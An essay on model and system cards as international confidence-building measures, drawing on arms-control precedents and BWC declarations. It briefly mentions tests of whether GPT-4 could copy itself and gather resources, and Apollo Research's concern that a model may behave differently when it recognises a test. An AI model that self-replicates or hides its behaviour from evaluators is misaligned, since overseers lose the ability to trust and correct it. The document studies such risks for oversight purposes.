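# Model cards and system cards as a transparency tool for international security

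## Model cards, system cards and confidence-building measures

A model card is a short structured document that describes one trained machine-learning model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document that describes a model as deployed, including its safeguards, red-teaming results and risk assessments. Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules meant to prevent misuse of a model. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. The developer writes both kinds of card for customers, researchers and regulators, usually to accompany a release.

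A state that cannot tell what a rival's AI can do may assume the worst. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop, lists model cards and system cards among the ways to reduce that uncertainty. Whether a card can do this between rivals depends on whether officials on the other side can read it, whether anyone but the developer can check it, and how much the developer stands to gain by misreporting.

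### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Developers at the time released models with little documentation, and people found systematic errors only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components already published datasheets showing how a part performs under different test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a similar document for models, one or two pages long.

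Their template has nine sections. The table fills them in for an invented classifier that marks warships in satellite images of ports.

| Section | Entry for the invented classifier |
|---|---|
| Model details | A mapping institute built version 2 in March 2024; convolutional neural network; licence and contact address |
| Intended use | Helps trained analysts sort images of ports. Out of scope: open sea, naming a ship's class, aiming weapons |
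| Factors | Cloud, image sharpness, sea ice, region. The institute tested only cloud and sharpness |
| Metrics | Share of warships missed; share of civilian ships wrongly marked as warships |
| Evaluation data | 4,000 images of warships, 1,000 for each combination of clear or cloudy sky and sharp or coarse image; 4,000 images of civilian ships |
| Training data | 90,000 commercial images. The supplier's contract forbids release, so the card gives only the share from each region |
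| Quantitative analyses | Misses 5% of warships under clear sky and 20% under cloud; 6% in sharp images and 19% in coarse ones; 31% in images both cloudy and coarse |
| Ethical considerations | A false alarm could feed a crisis, so an analyst should confirm every result |
| Caveats and recommendations | No tests on sea ice or decoy ships; both need testing before wider use |

The breakdown in the quantitative analyses is the central part of the proposal. This classifier misses 12.5% of all 4,000 warship images, but that average does not show how badly it performs when cloud and coarse images coincide. Mitchell and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in a real classifier that detects smiles. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups.

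The choice of metric also matters because readers care about different errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who run a surveillance system may care most about what it misses, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. They therefore recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. In the case of the warship classifier, the navy using it would worry more about missed warships, and the navy being watched would worry more about false alarms.

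Much of a model card's content is optional. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask developers to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted a basic outline of the training data where contracts or trade secrets prevent fuller disclosure. They conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and doubted that standards could soon prevent deliberately or accidentally misleading cards. They recommended using cards alongside third-party audits and adversarial testing.

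Developers have since filled in the technical entries most readily. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% of the cards gave the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. The cards often mentioned safety evaluations and limitations, but rarely in depth.

### From model to system

The model card template suits a classifier with one task and a measurable error rate. It is less suited to a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Some of the worst outcomes would also come from deliberate misuse. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardised evaluation reports, notes that the model card has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

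Users also rarely interact with a model on its own. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. Developers add an interface, links to other software, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. A change to any of these can change what users get, even if the model's weights, the numerical values it acquired in training, stay the same.

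Meta formalised the system card. Its first, in February 2022, explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that Meta introduced the format because similar image classifiers can be used in one system to flag harmful content and in another to recommend posts, and a model card covers neither use. Meta wrote the cards for laypeople as well as experts, and later offered 22 of them in 22 languages. It acknowledged that cards date quickly because its systems change constantly, that adding or deleting a single word when simplifying a technical explanation can invalidate it, and that too much detail can help an attacker.

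OpenAI adopted the term "system card" for generative models, first for its image generator DALL·E 2 and then, in March 2023, for its language model GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* cites model cards and system cards as inspiration, and treats use policies, access controls and monitoring as parts of the system. The LessWrong discussion *GPT-4* puts the card's length at 60 pages.

A card now normally covers capabilities (often as scores on benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks), limitations, red teaming and safeguards. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI also listed as a limitation that GPT-4 tended to invent facts, though it scored 19 percentage points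 higher than its predecessor at avoiding this on one internal test.

In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described both an early version of the model with minimal safeguards and the version it launched. The early version posed greater risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and added classifiers to its monitoring. An outsider who tests only the launched version therefore learns much more about the safeguards than about what the model could do without them.

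OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in its own exercise. It had hand-picked the examples in the card, and its red teamers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, a bias that would matter more to a foreign government than to an American customer. But OpenAI (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and data from the technical report that contains the card, citing competition and safety.

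Later cards vary in form. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* separates safeguards inside the image model from those around it, such as classifiers that screen a user's request. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator, covers data filtering, safeguards, red teaming and safety evaluations in about six pages. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that the GPT-5 card includes evaluations by outside organisations.

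Coverage has been patchy too. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records that Google published a card for its model PaLM 2 but nothing for Bard, the chatbot built on it. Meta gave a source-by-source breakdown of the training data for its LLaMA model, but described LLaMA 2's data only as a new mix of public sources. A card's contents are a better guide to what it covers than its title, because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, "model cards" often discuss whole systems and "system cards" often discuss bare models.

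### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps, often voluntary, that states or other parties take to reduce mistrust and the risk of miscalculation. The term entered diplomacy during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the history behind two standard examples.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link between their leaders over telegraph and radio circuits. They used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, among other occasions. A hotline lets a leader ask what an alarming move means before responding to it, but it reveals nothing about either side's weapons.

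In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give one another advance notice of major military exercises and to allow observers, on a voluntary basis. Tanks gathering near a border look much the same whether they are there to train or to invade, but a neighbour that knows the place and dates of an exercise can compare the notice with what its own satellites and observers report. Much of the notice's value comes from that comparison. AI offers no ready equivalent, because a foreign government cannot see how a closed model, one whose weights stay with the developer, performed in private tests.

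A treaty with inspections goes further than confidence-building measures because it legally binds its parties and lets inspectors check compliance on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) cite this as a precedent for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Shoker and colleagues argue that confidence-building measures, which are less demanding, are easier to negotiate and attract states unwilling to stake their full credibility on a treaty. Parties can also modify or discard them more easily, which helps when the technology moves fast but leaves little to rely on if relations worsen.

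European confidence-building measures began as voluntary notices, gained provisions for verification in the Stockholm Document of 1986, and included on-site inspections by the Vienna Document of 1990. Shoker and colleagues hope that AI measures could likewise start small and grow into formal rules. Puscas reports, however, that in UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace binding law, while Türkiye wanted to give such measures priority.

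### Four levels of outside access

Outsiders can check different claims depending on what the developer provides besides the card. Four levels of access are enough to distinguish the cases: the card alone, queries to the model, the model's weights, and the developer's internal records.

A reader who has **only the document** can check whether the card is complete and whether its figures agree with each other, with earlier cards and with the developer's other public statements. An expert can also judge whether the tests were suitable for the claims. Neither can verify from the document that the warship classifier misses 5% of warships under a clear sky, so they have to trust the developer on that figure.

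**Queries** let an outsider send inputs to the model and study the outputs. The outsider can then test the 5% figure on images the developer has never seen, or check claims about a chatbot's benchmark scores or its refusal to help with a given crime. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system.

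Casper and colleagues explain that queries can refute a claim of safety by revealing a failure, but no finite number of them can guarantee that a model has none. Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends using versions without refusal training or filters to estimate what a model could do at worst. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it saw in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

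**Access to the weights** lets an outsider retrain the model, examine its internal activity and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. This level of access is suited to testing whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely does not show it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Anyone can run such tests on an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. The developer of a closed model can allow many of them through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its servers.

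The model's weights are poor evidence of how the developer behaved. To assess that, an outsider needs **internal records**: training data, accounts of computing use, full results of internal tests, incident reports, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. These help check claims that the developer ran the tests in the card, published the unfavourable results and followed its own rules for release. They can also reveal a more capable model that the developer has kept private. Records cannot show how a model will respond to a new input, so a thorough check needs access to both the records and the model.

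Developers often give assurances about their records instead of sharing the records themselves. OpenAI, for example, assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues class such statements as minimal disclosure. Evaluators can also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

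A developer could also falsify its records. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how well their conclusions would withstand deception. They call an audit "treaty-grade" if its conclusions would hold even if the company took every opportunity to cheat. Such an audit would need tamper-evident logs, checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections. In January 2026 they judged treaty-grade audits infeasible, though they thought verifying cooperation between the United States and China might eventually require them.

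Deeper access also creates a risk for the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* states that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms can limit that risk with a commercial auditor, but they are harder to enforce against a rival state. Brundage and colleagues expect competing governments to refuse each other deep access, and propose independent auditors as intermediaries.

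## The 2023 proposal to use system cards between states

Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings of the workshop in August 2023. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held it for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The 23 named authors came from ten organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several think tanks, and ten of them worked for companies. None of the organisations was a government department, and none was Chinese or Russian. The proposal for reassurance between rivals therefore appears to have come mostly from one side, although some participants chose to remain anonymous.

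The participants focused on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation caused by misperception. They listed seven measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, model and system cards, labels or watermarks that show where content came from, joint red teaming, table-top exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Shoker and colleagues caution that these are not equally feasible. For example, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. A card has the advantage that its author publishes it beforehand, so it does not depend on anyone answering a call during a crisis.

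The main argument for cards is that they can describe a model's capabilities without giving readers access to the model or the research behind it. This matters because states avoid security agreements that expose too much of what they can do. Shoker and colleagues also treat performance and safety as separate fields of research. A model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, for example, while its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. A company can therefore publish its safety work and keep its methods for improving performance private, as many already do.

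Developers have written long cards without revealing their methods. Anthropic published a long card for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### Cards for military systems

Shoker and colleagues want the cards of foundation models used in defence to cover how people work with the system and whether they rely on it too much. They describe how the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 civilians, after the ship's Aegis air-defence system misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgement and did not pass on his assessment. An error rate for Aegis alone would not reveal this risk, so a useful card would also have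 to report how crews behave when the system is wrong.

After an accident, outsiders could consult the card to help judge whether a person or a machine was responsible. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the need with the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. The drone dives at its target and explodes, and it has both a manual and an autonomous mode.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of Libya's Government of National Accord had used drones and other weapons to pursue retreating troops near Tripoli a year earlier. In a passage that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Newspapers then reported that killer robots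 might have been used in war.

The evidence was thin. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* noted that the panel attributed the claim to a single confidential source. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel also did not say for certain that the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

Turkish military sources gave a different account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that the drones had flown in Libya several times, but maintained that they flew autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive also insisted that an operator has to press a button, the EurAsian Times reported. STM had a political reason to deny using autonomy but also a commercial reason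 to advertise it, and according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*, the company said that Kargu drones can select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives little weight to statements from contractors or users, because a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a user's denials. Witnesses on the ground could not have told whether the drone was autonomous, because it would have looked the same under manual control. UNIDIR adds that even a drone's internal parts do not always show what it can do.

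A system card could have clarified what the Kargu-2 drone was capable of by describing its autonomous mode, the decisions left to the operator and how often its image recognition mistakes civilians for soldiers. But the dispute was mainly about which mode the operators used on particular flights in 2020, and an investigator would need mission logs or similar records to determine that. The Kargu-2 is therefore a weaker example of the usefulness of system cards than Shoker and colleagues suggest.

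### Finding, reading and checking a card

Shoker and colleagues also described problems with their proposal. In 2023, many cards were hosted on code-sharing sites such as GitHub, which policymakers seldom visit, and people outside machine learning could find the format hard to follow. Developers can easily publish cards elsewhere, as Anthropic now does on its own website, but length and technical language are harder to fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its four-page summary still assumes some knowledge of the field. Researchers have tested documents written for non-specialists, and those trials give a better idea of what officials could understand.

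Checking a card's claims is the more serious difficulty. Outsiders often have no access to a foundation model unless its developer releases the weights. Shoker and colleagues note that even a model the public can use may differ from the one in the card, because cards often documented the base model. A base model is the product of the first, longest stage of training. Developers usually fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and release only the fine-tuned version. An outsider who failed to reproduce a figure could then not tell whether the developer had misreported it or had tested a different model.

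This objection no longer applies in its original form to Anthropic's September 2026 card. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final versions of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic identifies the version it used for each evaluation. But there is now a similar gap between the public and restricted versions. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations.

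Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic misuse on Mythos 5.1, because safeguards would have hidden what the model can do. For one test of running influence campaigns, it used a "helpful-only" variant that it does not offer to the public. A foreign official with an ordinary subscription cannot repeat these tests, because Fable 5.1 may decline to answer.

Instead of only refusing a request, some safeguards switch to a different model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes one that switches to an older Opus model for requests about developing advanced language models, so a tester who triggers it is measuring the older model. Anthropic also sometimes infers one version's results from the other's. For example, it ran its automated alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deception, on Mythos 5 and expected similar results for Fable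 5 because the underlying model is the same.

Anthropic also describes the versions inconsistently in the September card. In one place it describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, and in another as having none. An official comparing two countries' models would need to know which is true. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, but it also let outside evaluators test versions with and without training to avoid harm. Such evaluators can examine restricted versions as well as public ones, but a rival government would have to trust both the evaluators and Anthropic's choice of them.

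### Why an author might misreport

Shoker and colleagues worry most that adversaries may exaggerate or under-report what their base models can do. A government might overstate its AI to deter an attack, and a company to attract investment. A government might also under-report to hide a military advantage, and a company to avoid rules that apply only to more capable models.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why such incentives are hard to remove. He starts from the puzzle that war is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and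 no split of $100 can satisfy both.

If states shared what they know about their strength, they would remove the disagreement and reveal a settlement. But each state also wants the larger share and may get it by appearing stronger than it is. A state does better to conceal its strength if, for instance, disclosure would expose it to attack or spoil a surprise strike. Shoker and colleagues cite Fearon to support the view that accurate information generally favours stability, but his argument also explains why states cannot be relied on to provide it.

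Fearon then considers whether a state can solve the problem by making an announcement. In his model, state A decides how much to demand from state B, and B can first announce what it would fight for. B loses nothing by making this announcement. If some announcements led A to demand less, B would always make the one that led to the smallest demand, however weak or strong B was. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war does not change.

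An announcement is more informative when making it involves a sacrifice or risk. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing an alliance and exposing leaders to political damage at home if the announcement proves false. The closest equivalent for a card is a penalty for misreporting, such as lost customers, a lawsuit or a fine. A company with many customers therefore has some reason to be accurate, at least about the product it sells, but a defence ministry describing a secret system has much less.

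Customers are also better at exposing exaggeration than under-reporting. Thousands of programmers will soon find out whether a model can write reliable software as the company claims, but most of them will never notice if the company does not report a dangerous ability that its safeguards block.

Some errors are accidental. Puscas notes that governments have submitted incorrect declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention because they were short of time or their agencies failed to coordinate. A rival that discovers such an error may still think it was deliberate.

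### What a reassuring report is worth

The most valuable reassurance a rival could get from a card is that a model falls below some threshold of danger. In its September 2026 card, for example, Anthropic concludes, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The value of such a report depends on how often a developer would say the same about a model above the threshold.

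In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, an official believes before reading any cards that 300 (30%) are dangerous, meaning above the threshold. The developers of the 700 safe models always report "below". The table shows how the official's estimate after reading the cards depends on how honest the developers of the dangerous models are.

| Dangerous models reported as "below" | Independent test | Dangerous models still apparently safe | All models still apparently safe | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
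|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 30 | 730 | 4% |
| 80% | None | 240 | 940 | 26% |
| 100% | None | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 80% | Catches 80% of dangerous models | 48 | 748 | 6% |

If developers misreport only 10% of dangerous models, a "below" report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 4%. If they misreport 80%, the chance falls only to 26%. If they misreport all of them, it stays at 30%, and the report is as uninformative as the costless announcement in Fearon's model.

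An independent test makes a large difference even when most developers of dangerous models are dishonest. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models finds 192 of the 240 that had passed as safe, and the chance that a model still passing as safe is dangerous drops from 26% to 6%. Most of the benefit comes from the test rather than the cards, because the test alone would have left 60 dangerous models among 760, or 8%.

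This calculation assumes that the test never flags a safe model. If it flagged 5% of the safe models, it would flag 35 of them along with 192 dangerous ones, so about 15% of the resulting accusations against developers would be false. A false accusation between rival states could itself cause a crisis.

The calculation also assumes that no developer exaggerates how dangerous a model is. An "above" report looks trustworthy in the example because only dangerous models receive one. If the developers of 10% of the safe models reported "above" to impress investors or deter an enemy, there would be 70 such reports about safe models and 60 about dangerous ones. An official could then not take an "above" report at face value either.

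### Joint red teaming

Because cards are hard to check, Shoker and colleagues recommend supporting them with other activities, in particular joint red teaming by people from several organisations or countries. Much of this work needs little background in machine learning, so officials could take part and see for themselves what a model does. Joint red teaming could therefore make cards easier to understand as well as to check.

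Shoker and colleagues point to two precedents. Companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI planned to open their models to public red teaming at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended Locked Shields in 2022, an annual cybersecurity exercise hosted by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Neither is a precedent for the hardest case, in which rivals examine each other's most capable closed models. Shoker and colleagues also observe that even simulation exercises can be difficult to organise where trust is low.

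The host of an exercise also decides which model the visitors see. It could offer the public version, with all its safeguards, or an older one. Suppose that for this reason the test in the example caught only 20% of the dangerous models that developers had reported as "below". If the test found nothing, the chance of danger would fall only from 26% to 22%. A host that wanted to hide a capability would have every reason to arrange such an exercise, because it could later cite the visitors' failure to find anything.

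Export law can also keep foreign participants in a joint exercise from examining the most important questions. US arms-export rules restrict which technical information about weapons Americans may share with foreigners. Shoker and colleagues report that many AI companies avoid the problem by red teaming only with information that the rules do not control. A joint exercise limited in this way could test a model's knowledge of published chemistry but might miss the weapons-related ability that a rival fears most.

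Joint red teaming is better at exposing exaggeration than at showing that a dangerous capability is absent. To show absence, the visitors would need access to the host's most capable model without its safeguards, which few governments would readily give a rival.

### The security cost of transparency

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation for that reluctance that does not assume states want to cheat. An arms control deal needs enough monitoring to make it likely that cheating is caught, but monitoring may also reveal where a state is weak and how best to attack it. If any arrangement that satisfies the monitoring side exposes the other side too much, no deal is possible, even though both would save money by making one.

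In the model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches for signs of it. The first state weighs its expected gain from arming against what it would lose if the other noticed and ended the deal. A deal can hold without inspections if spies, intercepted messages and satellite images make discovery likely enough. Otherwise the first state has to allow inspections, which may worsen its prospects in a war. As in the example of the 1,000 models, monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm.

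Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq before the 2003 war. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so the inspections never reassured the outside world. By the same reasoning, a government's refusal to let foreigners examine an AI model is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

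Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of large warships, which each side could verify through espionage. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each could monitor by itself, and the two sides accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they judged the security risk to be low. AI capabilities are hard to monitor this way because satellites cannot show what a model can do.

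Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, and warn that readers may infer things from them that the author never meant to disclose. This weakens the claim that a card protects secrets because it withholds the model. For example, the invented warship classifier described earlier misses 31% of warships in images that are both cloudy and coarse. A navy that published this figure would show its rival that moving ships under cloud could help hide them. Publishing only the overall average would reveal less, but it would also make the card much less useful for judging when the system might fail in a crisis.

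Some workshop participants worried that machine learning might improve sensors enough to make submarines easy to find, which would undermine states that depend on submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An accurate card for such a system could alarm those states.

Disclosure carries less security risk for commercial models, whose developers already sell access to them, and for information about procedures. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states could publish their minimum safety standards, or name the officials who must approve a worrying capability, without describing any particular system. Puscas's 2024 list of possible AI measures for UN member states includes sharing good testing practices and publishing outlines of how governments review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, but it does not include model cards or system cards.

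## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The closest precedent for system cards between rivals is a set of yearly reports that states have exchanged since 1987 under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It allows vaccine research and other peaceful work, which may need much the same laboratory equipment as weapons work. Britain's draft included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped it from the final text, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

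In 1986 the parties to the convention agreed to exchange information each year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". These reports are officially confidence-building measures, though people often call them declarations. Daniel Feakes, who heads the small UN unit that collects them, said in a 2025 session that they are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", because they were not designed for judging whether a state complies (United Nations, 2025). No inspectorate checks them. In December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

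### What the forms ask

The 1986 agreement covered high-containment laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the parties added biodefence programmes, legislation, past weapons programmes, and vaccine plants. They dropped the form on scientific contacts in 2011 and have changed little else. The table lists the current forms, as described in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), beside some evidence a foreign reader could compare them with.

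| Form | What it asks for | Possible outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Name, location and general activities of high-containment laboratories | Satellite images, staff publications, a visit if the host agrees |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence research and development | Published budgets and papers |
| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern | News and medical reports |
| C | Efforts to publish relevant research | Scientific journals |
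| E | Laws and regulations | Published statutes |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Archives, former staff |
| G | Vaccine production plants | Licences, company information |

A state with nothing to report can tick a box on the cover sheet. On the forms, states give a laboratory's location and a broad description of its work, but a reader cannot tell from the answers whether the staff also do other work.

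The entries that outsiders can check most easily have become the least useful. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). Several regarded parts of the forms as redundant because outbreak reports and scientific papers are now online. Some also warned that the forms may not cover dangerous research in laboratories below the highest level of containment. A rival would most want to know about secret military work, which leaves the least public evidence.

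### Who files and who reads

Only 17 states filed a report under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987. The number rose to 43 in 1991 and fell to 35 in 2003. It first reached half of the parties in 2021, when 92 filed, and peaked at 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

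Training helped more states file. The unit, which has four staff posts, has run 55 training activities since 2022, and the number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The first report takes the most work because officials have to find out which ministries, universities and companies hold the information. Many states keep filing after that. Shearer and colleagues calculated that 88 of the 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier had filed in at least half of the years since.

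Every party to the convention can read every report, but most states keep theirs from the public. In 2023, 31 of 104 reports were public, and in August 2025 the share was about 35%. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues said that some governments may not know their reports are restricted. Academics and campaign groups, who might otherwise do the analysis that governments lack time for, cannot read the restricted reports.

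Language is another barrier. A state may file in any of the UN's six official languages, and the UN has no budget for translating the reports. Until 2006 it compiled them in their original languages into a document, typically over 1,000 pages long, and sent printed copies to diplomatic missions. Of the 437 reports filed between 2017 and 2021, 67% were in English, 8% in Russian and 1% in Chinese. An official who knew only English could not read about a third of them, probably including those from Russia and China.

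One expert whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for human translation, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. The UN unit added machine translation to its website in 2024, but it had said the tool would work only on public reports, because the tool sends the text to outside software. Most reports are restricted, and parties would still have to translate those themselves.

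Few officials seem to read the reports closely. At a workshop in late 2024, the UN unit asked the national officials responsible for the reports whether they looked at those of other states. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29% said they never did, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% regularly. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative, and intelligence analysts may well read a suspected rival's report more carefully than these officials do. But 77% of the respondents saw value in discussing the reports collectively, which suggests that a lack of time and shared analysis matters more than a lack of interest. The UN unit cannot provide that analysis, because the parties have authorised it to count reports but not to analyse their contents.

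### How accurate are the reports?

Nobody can give an error rate for the reports, since that would require comparing them with what laboratories actually do. The next best evidence comes from Shearer and colleagues, who present the opinions of people who write and read the reports. Many worried about inaccurate or missing information. They suspected certain states of deliberate omissions, but also described innocent causes, such as different understandings of what counts as biodefence, translation problems, and too few staff to check a draft.

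A reader who finds a discrepancy has no routine way to resolve it. Parties can consult one another formally under the convention, but that may look like an accusation, and only a few delegations described raising questions about reports directly with another state. Several interviewees wanted a friendlier procedure for follow-up questions. Others feared that any such procedure would discourage states from filing. Because the system is voluntary, a state that dislikes being questioned can stop filing or report less.

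### The Soviet declarations

The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme while it joined the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to expand it between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the new programme in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The programme's scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more suitable as weapons. Many worked for Biopreparat, its civilian branch.

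In 1986, Soviet diplomats nevertheless offered to declare hazardous facilities and the basic direction of their research, and expressed surprise that the United States had reacted badly to their proposals for legally binding verification. A government's support for transparency was evidently weak evidence that it had nothing to hide.

In October 1987 the Soviet Union named about 20 laboratories equipped to handle very dangerous organisms, four of them military. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*, published the following month, reported that one of the four was in Sverdlovsk, a city near the Urals where anthrax had killed people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American officials believed anthrax had escaped from the military laboratory. The Americans also noticed that Soviet officials had not listed anthrax among the agents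 studied at any of the four military sites.

The Soviet declaration correctly gave the location of a suspicious laboratory but did not reveal its weapons work. It also left out some sites. In a June newsletter from UNIDIR (1991), the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson quoted an American government report which maintained that illegal work was continuing and that "not all of these facilities were contained in the Soviet declaration".

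Insiders provided the decisive evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in autumn 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). Pasechnik's account led Britain and the United States to press Moscow privately for access, and a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment that did not fit well with the peaceful research their hosts described, but the hosts denied any weapons work. The two governments kept the visits secret, and Meselson, writing five months later, still saw no sign that Moscow would invite foreigners to the suspected sites.

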